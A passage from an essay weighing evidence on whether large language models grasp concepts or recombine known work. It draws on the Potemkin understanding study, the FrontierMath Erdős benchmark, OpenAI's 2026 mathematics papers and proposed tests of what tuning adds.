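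"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed about 40% of the time to produce an example or edit one to fit, and they misclassified about 28% of examples. The paper reports the misclassification rate as 55% because it uses a scale on which random guessing would score 100%. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that it didn't rhyme.

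Such contradictions are evidence against the model using a single stable concept in every task. They fit recombination better, because definitions of rhyme schemes are common in text and a model can assemble one without connecting it to its own writing. But several of the failures may have narrower causes. A language model processes tokens instead of sounds, which makes rhyming unusually hard. People also break rules that they can explain, so the result needs a human comparison on the same application tasks, not only on the definitions. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages aren't reliable estimates for current ones.

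### Sixty-eight open problems

Mathematics offers a clearer test of the first claim, because a model can't copy a proof that nobody has written. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests models on 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, nearly all from problems posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues these problems, chose the ones he considered most interesting and difficult. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, no internet access and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. It had to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

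A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. Scores this low are weak evidence for the ranking, since a model with Astra's success rate would resolve none of the 68 about 13% of the time. The repeat runs are more informative, because Astra resolved the same two conjectures in every further attempt that finished, ten out of ten, while each of the other models had failed on both.

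With larger budgets and different settings, Astra resolved three more conjectures. All the attempts together cost over $220,000. One of the conjectures, from 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two selections have the same sum. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős asked whether the largest of n such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that the largest number can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ when n is large enough.

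Bloom's first impression is that Astra's six disproofs of one conjecture contain three distinct arguments, which would mean that Astra did not follow one fixed route to the answer. Astra failed to resolve the other 63 conjectures, despite completing 172 attempts on 56 of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had resolved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October, many of them through a large release by OpenAI.

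### The October manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published an unreleased model's results on open problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the model used on average the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro per problem. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 722 papers on 372 problems, out of about 4,000 that the model attempted, which is a success rate of around 9% if every result holds. OpenAI describes 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved.

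About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to turn out to be correct or fixable but some to contain serious errors. He is most concerned about the majority without a Lean proof.

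A Lean proof removes most doubt about the logic, but someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended problem and that the accompanying paper describes the same argument. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge checked an earlier OpenAI result on the Navier-Stokes equations for the motion of fluids and found that the Lean code and the paper don't match. Hansen thinks the code probably does contain a valid solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). In November, five physicists convened by OpenAI accepted a proof that Yang-Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. They had checked that the formal statement corresponded to the problem but did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

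The best-checked results are almost certainly correct, but experts have yet to understand many of them. That makes their originality hard to judge, because Lean confirms that a proof is correct but doesn't assess whether its ideas are new. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) points out that a theorem's absence from Lean's main library isn't good evidence of originality either, because the library omits many published results, as well as trivial ones that nobody bothered to add.

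### New proofs from old parts

If a model proves a conjecture that really was open, it can't have copied the whole proof. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems, but it had only located published solutions that Bloom didn't know about, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. An overlooked solution is much less likely for the 68 conjectures, because Bloom selected well-studied problems.

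A new proof doesn't rule out recombination. Every proof derives its conclusion from earlier results by accepted rules, and a proof can be new because nobody had combined those results before. Adamczewski and Bloom make this point about their own benchmark, noting that even a famous problem may be solvable with a small change to a known method.

Several of the AI results do look like recombinations of human work. In August, Astra found a group, a type of algebraic structure, that lacks a property called soficity. The key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, and one of the 2019 authors called the result both creative and elementary, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. Another proof from the same batch used an argument from a 2016 paper without crediting it. Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel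 Repetition*, reports that an AI proof in his own field starts where his 2016 paper stopped, then adds techniques that specialists in other fields probably know. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the Yang-Mills proof extends a programme from the 1980s that the physicist Edward Witten believes people could have finished by the 1990s if more had worked on it.

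Other results are harder to describe that way. The October release includes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who has worked on the conjecture for much of her career. She found the paper almost unreadable, but said that its argument uses a "completely new bizarre code". Quanta Magazine reports that an earlier AI proof used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem before, and that related techniques solved other important problems within days.

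*Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) argues that more computing lets a model search known types of object more thoroughly but doesn't give it new types. It presents this as a prediction that would be wrong if a system proposed a new type of object whose consequences later justified it. The code in the Unique Games proof is a possible example. Specialists would first have to decide whether it is a new type or an unusual member of an old one, and then find out whether it is useful elsewhere.

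Whether a step counts as new may also depend on the standard used. Das (2026), in *Proof Perplexity*, observes that one reader may dismiss a step as a combination of known results while another values it because nobody had seen the connection. Das proposes measuring how improbable a step is, given the existing literature in formal libraries. This would identify unusual steps, but a pointless detour can also be improbable. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) sorts ideas from the October release into new ones and new combinations, but an AI system made the initial classification, and the later mathematical review did not repeat every literature search. The list is useful for specialists to check, but it is not an independent assessment.

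"Mere recombination" also understates what these proofs require. If a proof needs five techniques in the right order and a mathematician knows 1,000, there are 10¹⁵ possible sequences. A program that tested a million a second would need about 32 years to try them all. Astra usually took less than a day per solution, so it must have been able to select techniques that were likely to help with an unsolved problem, rather than combining them blindly. That is a general ability even if every technique came from a published paper.

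The same can't yet be said of choosing what to work on. *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (2026), a March report on research agents, found that they were good at surveying and combining earlier ideas but poor at producing new concepts, and that they tended to patch a flawed approach rather than change direction. Later models may be better, but existing tests mainly measure whether a system can solve the problems it is given. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), which tested AI systems on problems that mathematicians had solved but not published, acknowledges that its organisers have no concrete way to test whether a system can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions. Some mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model posed some of the October questions itself, but OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked about this.

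*AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares how AI-written and human proofs of propositions in Euclid's *Elements* draw on earlier results, and reports a distinctive AI style. This counts against the idea that models simply imitate how people write proofs. But a system can recombine human results in ways no human would, so a distinctive style doesn't show whether its ideas are new.

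### What tuning contributes

Most of this evidence can't show what tuning adds. Othello-GPT and the orbit network never went through preference tuning. Ruis and colleagues traced answers to pretraining documents, and Mancoridis and colleagues studied finished models without comparing them with their base versions. The Creativity Index study is the exception, but it measures only wording.

The mathematics results are the most impressive but the least informative on this point. OpenAI hasn't published how Astra differs from GPT-5.6 Sol, and the differences could include pretraining data, size and reinforcement learning. Tuning was almost certainly necessary in practice, because a base model would be unlikely to spend 15 hours writing and correcting a Lean proof. Tuning may have taught the model to use ideas from pretraining reliably over a long task, as the selection hypothesis about RLVR suggests,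 or it may have taught methods of proof that the base model lacked. The idea that tuning mainly teaches style looks least plausible here.

Researchers could separate these accounts by running the same tests on a base model and on each tuned version of it. To test for potemkin understanding, they would ask every version to define and apply the same concepts, with worked examples in the prompt to show the base model the expected kind of answer. If tuning improved the definitions but not the applications, it would have made the model sound more knowledgeable than it was. If tuning also improved the applications, and did so for concepts absent from the tuning data, that would be evidence that it had strengthened an abstraction.

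Researchers could give the base model hints from a tuned model's proof and see how much help it needs. The base model probably already had most of the necessary knowledge if it can finish the proof after a one-line suggestion, but probably not if it fails even with a detailed outline. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar experiment with two 4-billion-parameter models, and a few of the tuned model's tokens were enough to recover most of its advantage on competition problems. Nobody has published such a test for the models that solve open problems, and their developers would have to run it or give outsiders access to the base versions.
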